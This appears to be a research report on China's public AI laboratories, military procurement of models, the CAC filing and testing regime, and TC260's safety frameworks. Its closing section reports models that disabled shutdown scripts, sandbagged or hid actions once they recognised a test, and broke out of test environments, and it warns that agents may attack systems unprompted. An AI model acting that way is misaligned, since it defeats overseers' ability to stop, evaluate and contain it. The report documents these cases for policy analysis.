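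The new form also makes it easier to hire managers from industry. Zhou Bowen, who has run Shanghai AI Laboratory since 2024, had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then director of AI research at the online retailer JD.com. WireScreen (2026) traced the careers of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, among them Wang Zhongyuan, who now heads BAAI.

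Zhou says that committees of researchers at his laboratory set scientific priorities and allocate resources, with young researchers playing a larger part than before. He also says that the laboratory backs young researchers' risky proposals, according to TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026). If the committees work as he describes, city officials decide how much money the laboratory gets but leave many scientific choices to its staff.

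Comparable figures for budgets and staff are scarce, and some of the large sums in press reports have little to do with research. When Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory in July 2020, participants at the ceremony signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (China Daily, 2020). Those deals included investment funds and industrial projects across the city, so the total is not a measure of the laboratory's budget.

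Laboratories also need computing power, which is scarcer than money. Chinese authorities have responded to American chip restrictions partly by pooling the country's computing power. According to MERICS, Peng Cheng Laboratory leads one of these efforts, which brings state laboratories and companies together to train large models. The state also runs a National Supercomputing Internet, whose website lets anyone download the weights of Chinese models.

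### What the main laboratories do

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most active in large models and now concentrates on models for scientists. Its *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) described a model with about a trillion parameters. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) presented the next model, which has 397 billion parameters. It handles text, images and long series of measurements, such as telescope data or recordings of brain activity.

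The laboratory taught this model to act as an agent using public collections that together hold about 215,000 programming and command-line tasks, 80,000 of them from Nvidia. It trained one version of the model to reason and another to use tools, then used both to teach a single model. It hid the test answers during this training and removed the later history of each software project so that the model could not earn a reward by looking up the solution.

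The laboratory also found a way to add specialist knowledge without retraining the large model. A separate model with 4 billion parameters learns a subject such as biology, and the system then mixes the two models' predictions for each token:

final probability = (1 − λ) × main model's probability + λ × specialist model's probability

For each token, a small router sets λ, the specialist's weight in the mixture, to a number between 0 and 1. If the main model gives the correct next token a probability of 20%, the specialist gives it 70%, and λ is 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%, or 40%. In the laboratory's tests, this method raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32.

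BAAI was the first of these laboratories to attract wide attention abroad. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because it was a mixture-of-experts model that used only some of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them. BAAI has since moved towards shared tools. Its FlagOS software, for example, helps developers run the same model on chips from different manufacturers, which is useful in China because the country is trying to replace Nvidia with several domestic suppliers.

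In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on a cluster of 2,048 Huawei Ascend chips. This was early evidence that a large model could be trained without Nvidia chips. PanGu-α did not lead to a model that competes with Kimi or Qwen today, and the laboratory now mainly organises computing power for others.

The Institute of Automation is much older and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation. In 2021 it introduced Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound. Dozens of the academy's institutes jointly developed a larger project, ScienceOne 100, which is a set of models and agents for research. Zeng Dajun, the Institute of Automation's deputy director, presents it as an "AI scientist" system that avoids the factual errors of ordinary chatbots.

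The academy credits ScienceOne with identifying more than 11 previously unknown ways that particles decay and with predicting every solar flare of the strongest class, according to Sputnik's *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, took its account from China's state-run Global Times. The solar result means little without the number of false alarms, since a system that predicted a flare every day would also predict every one that occurred.

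The work of Zhejiang Lab and BIGAI differs more from that of the companies. Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government founded with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, builds computing systems for scientists and has helped put AI computers on satellites. BIGAI doubts that larger language models alone will lead to general AI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are also exploring "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings. If that approach succeeds, rankings of language models will have left out some of the laboratories' most important work.

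### Are the laboratories at the frontier?

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the government develop China's most capable models. A secret government model could exist, but it would need many scarce chips and researchers. Around the end of 2024, MERICS had called state-backed laboratories "frontrunners" in China, in contrast to the United States, where large companies drive AI development, but that description does not fit 2026.

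The laboratories' best recent claim to the frontier is Atria Dawn Preview, an agent model from September 2026. 赵 (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, attributes it to Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the model's two contact addresses are at Fudan University, also in Shanghai. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), its developers compared it with six Chinese and American models on 16 benchmarks and reported that it scored highest on five. The table gives some of their results, with a dash where they had no score.

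| Benchmark | Atria Dawn Preview | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (tool use) | 53.8 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 86.5 | 84.5 | 78.7 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 78.3 | 85.4 | – | 90.2 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 50.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 68.0 |

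The five first places look better than they are, because Claude Opus 5 has no score on three of those tests. On the 12 tests where both models have scores, Claude is ahead on nine. The developers also ran the comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max came out.

Atria Dawn's developers started with Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 and trained it further on tasks whose results a program or an outside check could verify. The fairest comparison for judging what they added is therefore GLM-5.3, Z.ai's own next version. Atria Dawn does better on nine of the 15 tests run on both models and worse on six, including software engineering, command-line work and both tests of professional tasks. So a public laboratory can refine a strong model roughly as well as the company that made it, at least on tests the laboratory chose, but it still depended on the company for the original model.

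Other state-backed developers also build on companies' models. The newest Zidong Taichu model has about 9 billion parameters and uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B for language, 赵 reports. It came first among models of its size on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding, which is a good result in a narrow field. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with about 300 times as many parameters. Nex-AGI, a project of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, built its largest new model on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

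Intern-S2 is more competitive in science and mathematics. According to 赵's article, it beat existing open models overall on tests of long mathematical proofs and matched closed ones such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from early 2026, so even in these subjects the laboratory trailed the closed frontier by about half a year. That is similar to the lag of China's best companies, but only in the subjects for which the laboratory designed its model.

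### What companies gain from the laboratories

The laboratories have probably influenced frontier AI more through people than through models. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led Wu Dao at BAAI and co-founded Zhipu, now Z.ai. Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he founded Moonshot. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, earned his doctorate at the Institute of Automation. Researchers at BAAI could work on very large models before Chinese investors were willing to pay for them.

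Universities and foreign companies trained many of the same people, so the laboratories deserve only part of the credit. Tang Jie and his colleagues founded Zhipu in 2019, before Wu Dao existed. The movement of people from companies to laboratories has mattered too. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the computer-vision company SenseTime and was a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He spoke for the laboratory when CUHK announced a research partnership with it.

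Companies also use tools that the laboratories publish. Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass runs standard tests on language models, and its MinerU program turns scientific PDFs into text, tables and images that developers can use for training. A company gains little from keeping such tools to itself, and a public laboratory can maintain them without having to sell them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also does more safety research than most Chinese companies. It has published a framework for severe risks, as well as tests of whether models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards and whether they help with weapons of mass destruction. It leads work on Chinese standards for language models, according to MERICS. In 2024 Zhou called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety. The laboratory he runs is also trying to build more capable models, so he has the same conflict of interest as the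 heads of American AI companies who ask for caution.

The developers of Atria Dawn studied how much of their own research AI was already doing. They analysed 769 task records from 56 people, who judged that about a third of the tasks they had finished with AI would have been infeasible without it. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most final decisions. The share is a rough guess because participants rated their own work, but the study gives unusually detailed information about how a Chinese developer builds a model.

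### Military contracts

Chinese leaders have long wanted civilian technology to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced the policy of "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their aims have not changed. Public money alone does not make a laboratory a military contractor, so evidence about particular institutions has to come from PLA purchasing records.

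McFaul and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models. The 2,090 notices that include a value add up to $535.5 million, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA does not publish its secret contracts, so the true total is almost certainly higher.

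The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 of these contracts, worth at least $19.8 million. China Electronics Technology Group, the most successful state-owned arms company in the data, won 90. The Institute of Automation won five, including one for algorithms to process audio and another for a study of how AI could recognise magnetic anomalies, which navies use to find submarines. Both of these are for sensing and do not involve the institute's language models. The institute also holds patents on drone swarms and air combat.

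Firms that do not report state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies did, but the average value was about $170,000, less than a quarter of the state-owned companies' average. Among these firms, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Executives of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which is on an American blacklist, still held shares in iFlytek Digital after the two formally separated in 2021.

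### Military use of DeepSeek and Qwen

Tenders from 2025 show strong military interest in DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not verify all the tenders it saw, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools.

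McFaul and Bresnick found that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. A unit in Anhui wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training ground for cyber operations, with functions for "intelligent attack". Other requests were for systems using DeepSeek to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to spread propaganda.

These documents record what the military wanted, which may differ from what it received. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of similar requests as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. Contract awards are better evidence, but they do not show that a system works. One of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person company in China's coal belt that builds computers around Huawei chips. In February 2026 the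 PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

The tenders are also weak evidence of whether DeepSeek itself helps the military, because anyone can download its models' weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s. A contractor could therefore run it on a single server with no connection to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek would have no way of knowing.

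Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges it "very likely" that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have built intelligence tools with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University, as well as from Meta and OpenAI. This is an inference rather than a record of particular systems. Without evidence of direct help, the use of a model does not show that its developer, whether DeepSeek or Meta, works for the PLA.

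Reuters received no answer to its questions about military use from DeepSeek, the Chinese defence ministry, the state-owned arms maker Norinco, or the universities and defence firms whose papers and patents it had read. Alibaba did not comment on Qwen, and Huawei declined to comment on its chips. Their silence does not show whether the reports are accurate. Armed forces outside China also use commercial AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

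Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology claims that training DeepSeek uses about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class, and another study puts its size at an eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published the figures needed to check either claim. Researchers at an artillery academy warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets. They also considered V3 compact enough for small vehicles and R1 too large, although R1 was built from V3 and has the same number of parameters. Mistakes like this suggest that some of the papers are based more on enthusiasm for a famous Chinese model than on experience using it.

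Police forces are trying DeepSeek too, mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Cheung and Lau describe more ambitious plans to analyse faces and crowds on surveillance video, but most of these were still pilot projects in 2025.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting China's access to American chips would also hold back the PLA, because it adopts models that Chinese companies train on those chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the Chinese military cannot rely on American chips and does not need them. The records are evidence against his first claim, since the PLA issued hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They are less clear on the second, because many of the requests also required domestic technology. Chip limits could delay the better models that the PLA would adopt next, but would have little effect on the ones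 its contractors have already downloaded.

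## How an AI service is approved for public use in China

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights without permission, but a company must complete a filing with CAC, the internet regulator, before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on the model. In practice, filing is much like applying for a licence, because the company must assess the service against a long list of risks and regulators test it before it can launch.

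China's rules allow regulators to stop an AI service before launch, which few other countries' rules do. But they mostly cover what a chatbot writes, and they apply only to services offered to the public, so a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything.

### The rules in order

China has no general AI law. Regulators have instead written rules for one kind of service after another, and a chatbot can fall under several of them at once.

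| Rules | In force | What they cover | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | News feeds, search rankings, shopping recommendations | Companies must file influential algorithms |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Artificial text, voices, images and virtual people | Filing extends to synthetic media |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for influential services |
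| Content labelling standard | September 2025 | AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Cybersecurity in general, with a new article on AI | No new duties for AI developers |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Chatbots for lasting emotional interaction | Limits on addictive design and use of personal data |

The 2022 rules already required companies to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to carry out a security assessment, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). These companies also had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The deep synthesis rules then extended the filing duty to companies that generate artificial media and to those that supply them with the technology.

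The Interim Measures are the main rules for chatbots. CAC issued them with six other national bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect other people's rights. The older filing duty still applies, so a chatbot developer has to file its algorithm with CAC centrally and its generative service with the provincial cyberspace office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

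Of the four national standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on labelling is mandatory, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company. That standard sets the format of visible labels and the information that developers must embed in files.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). The new article on AI commits the government to supporting research, improving ethics guidelines and monitoring risks more closely. It creates no binding obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. Companies that complied with the earlier rules therefore had nothing new to do when the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

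### Which services need a filing

The Interim Measures exempt companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not apply to a Beijing start-up while it trains a language model for a planned chatbot app, or when its engineers use the model to write code. A factory that uses the start-up's model to search its own manuals is also exempt.

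Once the start-up offers the chatbot to the public, it needs a filing if the service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. These terms are vague, but a general chatbot that answers questions about news and politics for anyone who downloads it clearly fits them. The rules also apply to a company that sells access through a programming interface, because the official security standard treats it as a service provider.

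Foreign companies go through the same procedure for services they offer in China. On 15 July 2026 CAC announced that seven AI services running on phones had completed their filings, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI.

If a company builds an app that directly calls another company's model, and that model has already completed its filing, the company only has to register the app with the local cyberspace office. The regulator has already reviewed the model, so it does not need to repeat the full assessment for every app built on it. This gives app developers a strong reason to choose a filed model.

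### What the developer prepares

The start-up's main guide is a national standard written under TC260, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards. The current text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but developers have good reason to follow it because its introduction presents it as a basis for filing, testing and evaluation.

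Several of the companies covered by the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in tests their models can pass.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

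| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 20 |
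| Services with special safety needs | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

The start-up has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. Seventeen subjects need at least 50 questions each and another 14 need at least 20 each, for a total of 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week, so it can add words connected with a new scandal or protest within days.

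#### Limits on training data

The company has to check its training data at three points. Before collecting data from a source, it examines a random sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The term covers 29 of the 31 risks, all but the two for specialised services, so it includes discrimination and breaches of copyright as well as political content. After collecting the data, the company checks each source again against the same limit.

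The start-up must then filter all the remaining data. An assessor reviews at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The start-up therefore cannot train its model on data that is 5% unlawful, even though the limit for choosing sources is 5%.

The standard also requires consent to use personal information in training. If the start-up uses foreign data, it has to combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard specifies no ratio. A strict ratio would be hard to meet, given how much Western web data Chinese laboratories use.

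### A test with 1,000 questions

To test the finished model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and judge the answers. At least 90% must be free of all 31 risks:

failures allowed = 1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

A model fails if it gives more than 100 unacceptable answers. The test covers the model's own output, before any filter in the app blocks or changes it. People judge one set of answers and software judges another, and at least 90% of the answers in each set must be acceptable.

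The safety test allows a failure rate of up to 10%, but its questions should be ones that could provoke a bad answer, so a model that only just passes would do much better in ordinary conversation. Chance has little effect on the result unless the model's underlying failure rate is close to 10%. If each answer independently has an 8% chance of being unacceptable, the model will pass about 99% of the time, but if the chance is 12%, it will pass only about 3% of the time.

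Assessors separately test which questions the model refuses to answer. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses to discuss China would fail. It has to give answers that do not count as harming the national image, which is harder than refusing to answer.

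These percentages are averages over all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. A company that relied only on its own averages could overlook a serious weakness. For example, if 50 of the 2,000 questions are about incitement to subvert the state, about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000. The model could fail all 25 and still be allowed 75 more failures. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of its 500 questions are about incitement, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300, and the model can miss 15.

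### Review and decision

The start-up submits its assessment to the Beijing cyberspace office. Officials examine the documents and test the chatbot with their own questions. This check matters because the company wrote its own question bank and could have trained the model to do well on it. The CAC then makes the final decision at the national level.

Beijing's municipal government says that one-to-one guidance for applicants has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is fast for a procedure with two levels of review, but still a long time in a market where Moonshot replaced its flagship after about three months. Other provinces may well take longer, because Beijing's officials have unusually wide experience: the city accounts for about 30% of the country's filed models, according to Beijing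 Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed a filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 apps through the easier route. CAC announced 48 more filings for January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert recorded another 72 for March and April, bringing total filings to 868 by the end of April 2026.

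The total counts services, so it does not mean that China has hundreds of independent frontier models. It does show that filing has become routine. Regulators approve several hundred services a year, so filing is no longer a barrier that only the largest companies can overcome.

### After the launch

The start-up still has obligations after filing. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. It must handle complaints and employ enough staff to monitor a service of that size. Users who repeatedly enter prohibited material can lose access, and the company must announce this rule in advance. It must also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, through a setting they can reach in no more than four clicks.

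The company must repeat its own safety assessment after every important update. Because models change every few months, the company itself is likely to do much of the testing during a successful chatbot's life. Regulators can inspect the records, but a good first review gives only limited assurance about a model that has changed several times since.

TC260 has also published emergency guidance that sorts incidents into four levels of severity. AI Safety in China reports that companies are expected to notify regulators of significant incidents, such as a mass leak of sensitive data.

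### Enforcement and penalties

CAC leads enforcement, and provincial and local cyberspace offices do most of the daily work. The police and other ministries can act within their own fields. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer regulators to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. Criminal conduct can lead to prosecution.

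In April 2026 CAC began a national campaign against "chaos" in AI applications. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), which summarises CAC's announcement. They also removed more than six million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets. The targets included unfiled services, weak filters and missing labels. CAC gave only a combined total, so the number of companies that had skipped filing is unknown.

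During the campaign, Huawei began checking generative AI apps in its app store for filings and labels. A small developer might hope that CAC will not notice an unfiled chatbot, but it gains much less from the chatbot if a major app store will not carry it. CAC has also asked the public to report AI misuse, and its complaints centre has accepted reports about 14 kinds of misuse since June, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China's Reporting Center*.

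Individuals can also face criminal charges. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in what Merits & Tree calls China's first case of an AI service provider being criminally sentenced over pornographic content. The case was about what the service produced, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a company whose only offence was failing to file.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, is unsure how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly. This doubt is most convincing for training data. An official can question a chatbot in an afternoon, but it is much harder to check whether a company obtained consent for the personal information among trillions of tokens.

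### Why Doubao and Qwen removed their custom agents

On 10 April 2026, CAC and four other departments published rules on human-like AI services, a popular type of product. The rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and way of speaking for lasting emotional interaction, but not to customer service bots or workplace assistants.

Companies may not deliberately blur the line between a person and a machine, or design a service to replace real relationships or make users dependent on it. They may not exploit a user's age or illness to encourage unreasonable spending. Children and older people have extra protection. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) adds that companies may not give users' conversations to third parties. A company cannot escape liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous" behaviour.

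ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both let users create custom agents, which here means chatbots with their own character and instructions, not the programs companies sell to perform office tasks. Qwen announced that it would switch off human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao set its shutdown for 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and gave users until 15 October to retrieve their data. Qwen's users lost access to their agents' settings and old conversations. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested when their chat histories disappeared.

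ByteDance told users only that it was making necessary product adjustments, but the timing and similar decisions at three competitors leave little doubt that the rules were the reason. The rules do not ban artificial companions, but trying to keep them would have meant adding safeguards and supervising a huge number of characters invented by users, some of them for romance or emotional support. Removing the feature was much easier, and neither company depends on it for much of its income.

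The episode is good evidence that large Chinese companies take these rules seriously, because they gave up a feature their users liked before any regulator had publicly punished them for it. It also shows a drawback of broad rules, since many people lost harmless characters along with any that encouraged dependence. Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched six weeks later, is the sort of product the rules don't restrict.

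### What the system catches and what it misses

Launching an ordinary chatbot quickly is harder in Beijing than in San Francisco, because a Chinese regulator can refuse to let it open. American state laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, but they do not need a regulator's approval for each chatbot.

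The approval process is mostly aimed at dangers other than catastrophes. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control, although TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss such dangers. A chatbot that gave instructions for a weapon could still fail under the general ban on illegal content, but assessors would judge its answers to a set of questions, not measure how much it could help an expert determined to misuse it.

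The timing of approval leaves another gap, because a model can be dangerous before it has any public users. Somebody could steal its weights, for example, or it could act on its developer's computers in ways that nobody intended. The Interim Measures exempt internal work such as Alibaba's month of automated research with Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's use of an early version of Kimi K3 to write software for its chips.

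Publishing model weights is different from running a public service, and leading Chinese legal experts describe open-source release as exempt. But developers often launch a service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the rules may already apply by the time the weights come out. Even then, the rules have limited effect, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to answer questions it refused in the official test. Separate licensing rules limit the export of such models.

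#### The case for regulating services

Chinese legal and industry experts defended this design in the journal *Science*, arguing that regulating services, while leaving research and open-source release free, encourages innovation. They included Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of two proposed AI laws, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, the group also recognised that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and recommended more caution with frontier models.

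For most harms that a chatbot can cause, there is a good case for requiring approval only before public release. Fraud, defamation and bad medical advice affect the public only once people can use the service. Officials can also test a finished chatbot more easily than a half-trained model. If researchers needed permission for every experiment, they would lose months, and small companies would suffer most. The argument can be sound even though the employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek have an obvious interest in it.

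The defence is weaker for the few models capable enough to be dangerous before launch, as the group's own call for caution implies. Regulators could keep the exemption for ordinary research and require extra tests only above a certain level of capability. Zhang and his colleagues propose something similar, and they see the pass rates in the existing standard as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical safety requirements. The officials who run the filing system also have experience with hundreds of models, which would help if they had to test for more dangerous abilities.

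Human rights groups object to the system for a different reason. Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of how AI systems are designed and operated. The standard supports this criticism because it requires developers to filter political content out of the training data, test the model's answers and update the list of forbidden words every week. Chinese regulators see these measures as protecting national security and social stability. Much of the standard also covers matters that many democratic governments regulate, such as discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, but a company has to comply with all of it, including the political requirements.

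### The proposed AI law

China does not yet have a general AI law, which could close some of these gaps. An early government plan to send a draft to the legislature prompted several groups of scholars to publish their own versions. An updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and required ethics reviews in more cases, according to AI Safety in China. These drafts are influential because their writers advise officials, but they have no legal force.

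Later legislative plans used different wording, which some observers took as a sign that the government had dropped the idea. In essays that AI Safety in China summarised, Zhang Linghan argued instead that the approach was "evolving, not stalling" and that lawmakers could add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law, rather than hurry to pass a single new one. The amendment of the Cybersecurity Law a few months later fitted her description.

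The government has since become more openly supportive of a separate AI law. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on the law, Merits & Tree reported. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, had called for better AI governance the day before. Neither announcement included a date. AI Safety in China covered expert drafts of the law again in October. Until a law passes, a Chinese developer's main legal duty before launch is still to file its public service.

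## Severe risks in Chinese rules and company practice

Each year, Chinese authorities discuss in more detail the severe risks that the filing test leaves out, such as AI-aided cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. So far they have responded mainly with guidance, voluntary promises and testing programmes, none of which can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

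TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, also publishes China's main official list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A new version has come out every September since 2024, during national cybersecurity week. CAC guides the work, and research institutes and companies help write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Version | Released | Main additions | Loss of human control |
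|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Three groups of risk: flaws in AI itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | More than 30 practical measures and five levels of risk | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; prevention becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate sections on agents and robots, and a scheme for managing agents | Cases of models that evaded shutdown, misled testers or broke out of tests |

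Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mostly described what could go wrong. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a toolbox for later rules. Version 1.0 covered the risk that AI would help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also included the possibility that a future AI might become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

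Version 2.0 added instructions for each stage of a model's life cycle. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version if a new one has problems, and companies that deploy a model should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. TC260 also recommended kill switches.

The five levels of risk run from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for choosing a level: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The same model could therefore be a low risk as a writing aid and a major risk when it controls a city's water supply. These criteria make sense for a finished product but are harder to apply to an open-weight model, because the developer cannot know in advance who will use it or for what.

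#### What version 3.0 added

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss-of-control behaviour that models have reportedly already shown, which earlier versions treated as a future possibility. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid their actions, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments into real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

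TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind. It also warns that an agent given a legitimate task might launch an attack to complete it without being told to.

The framework criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't repair every copy. The criticism of open models is frank, given that China's leading developers mostly publish their weights.

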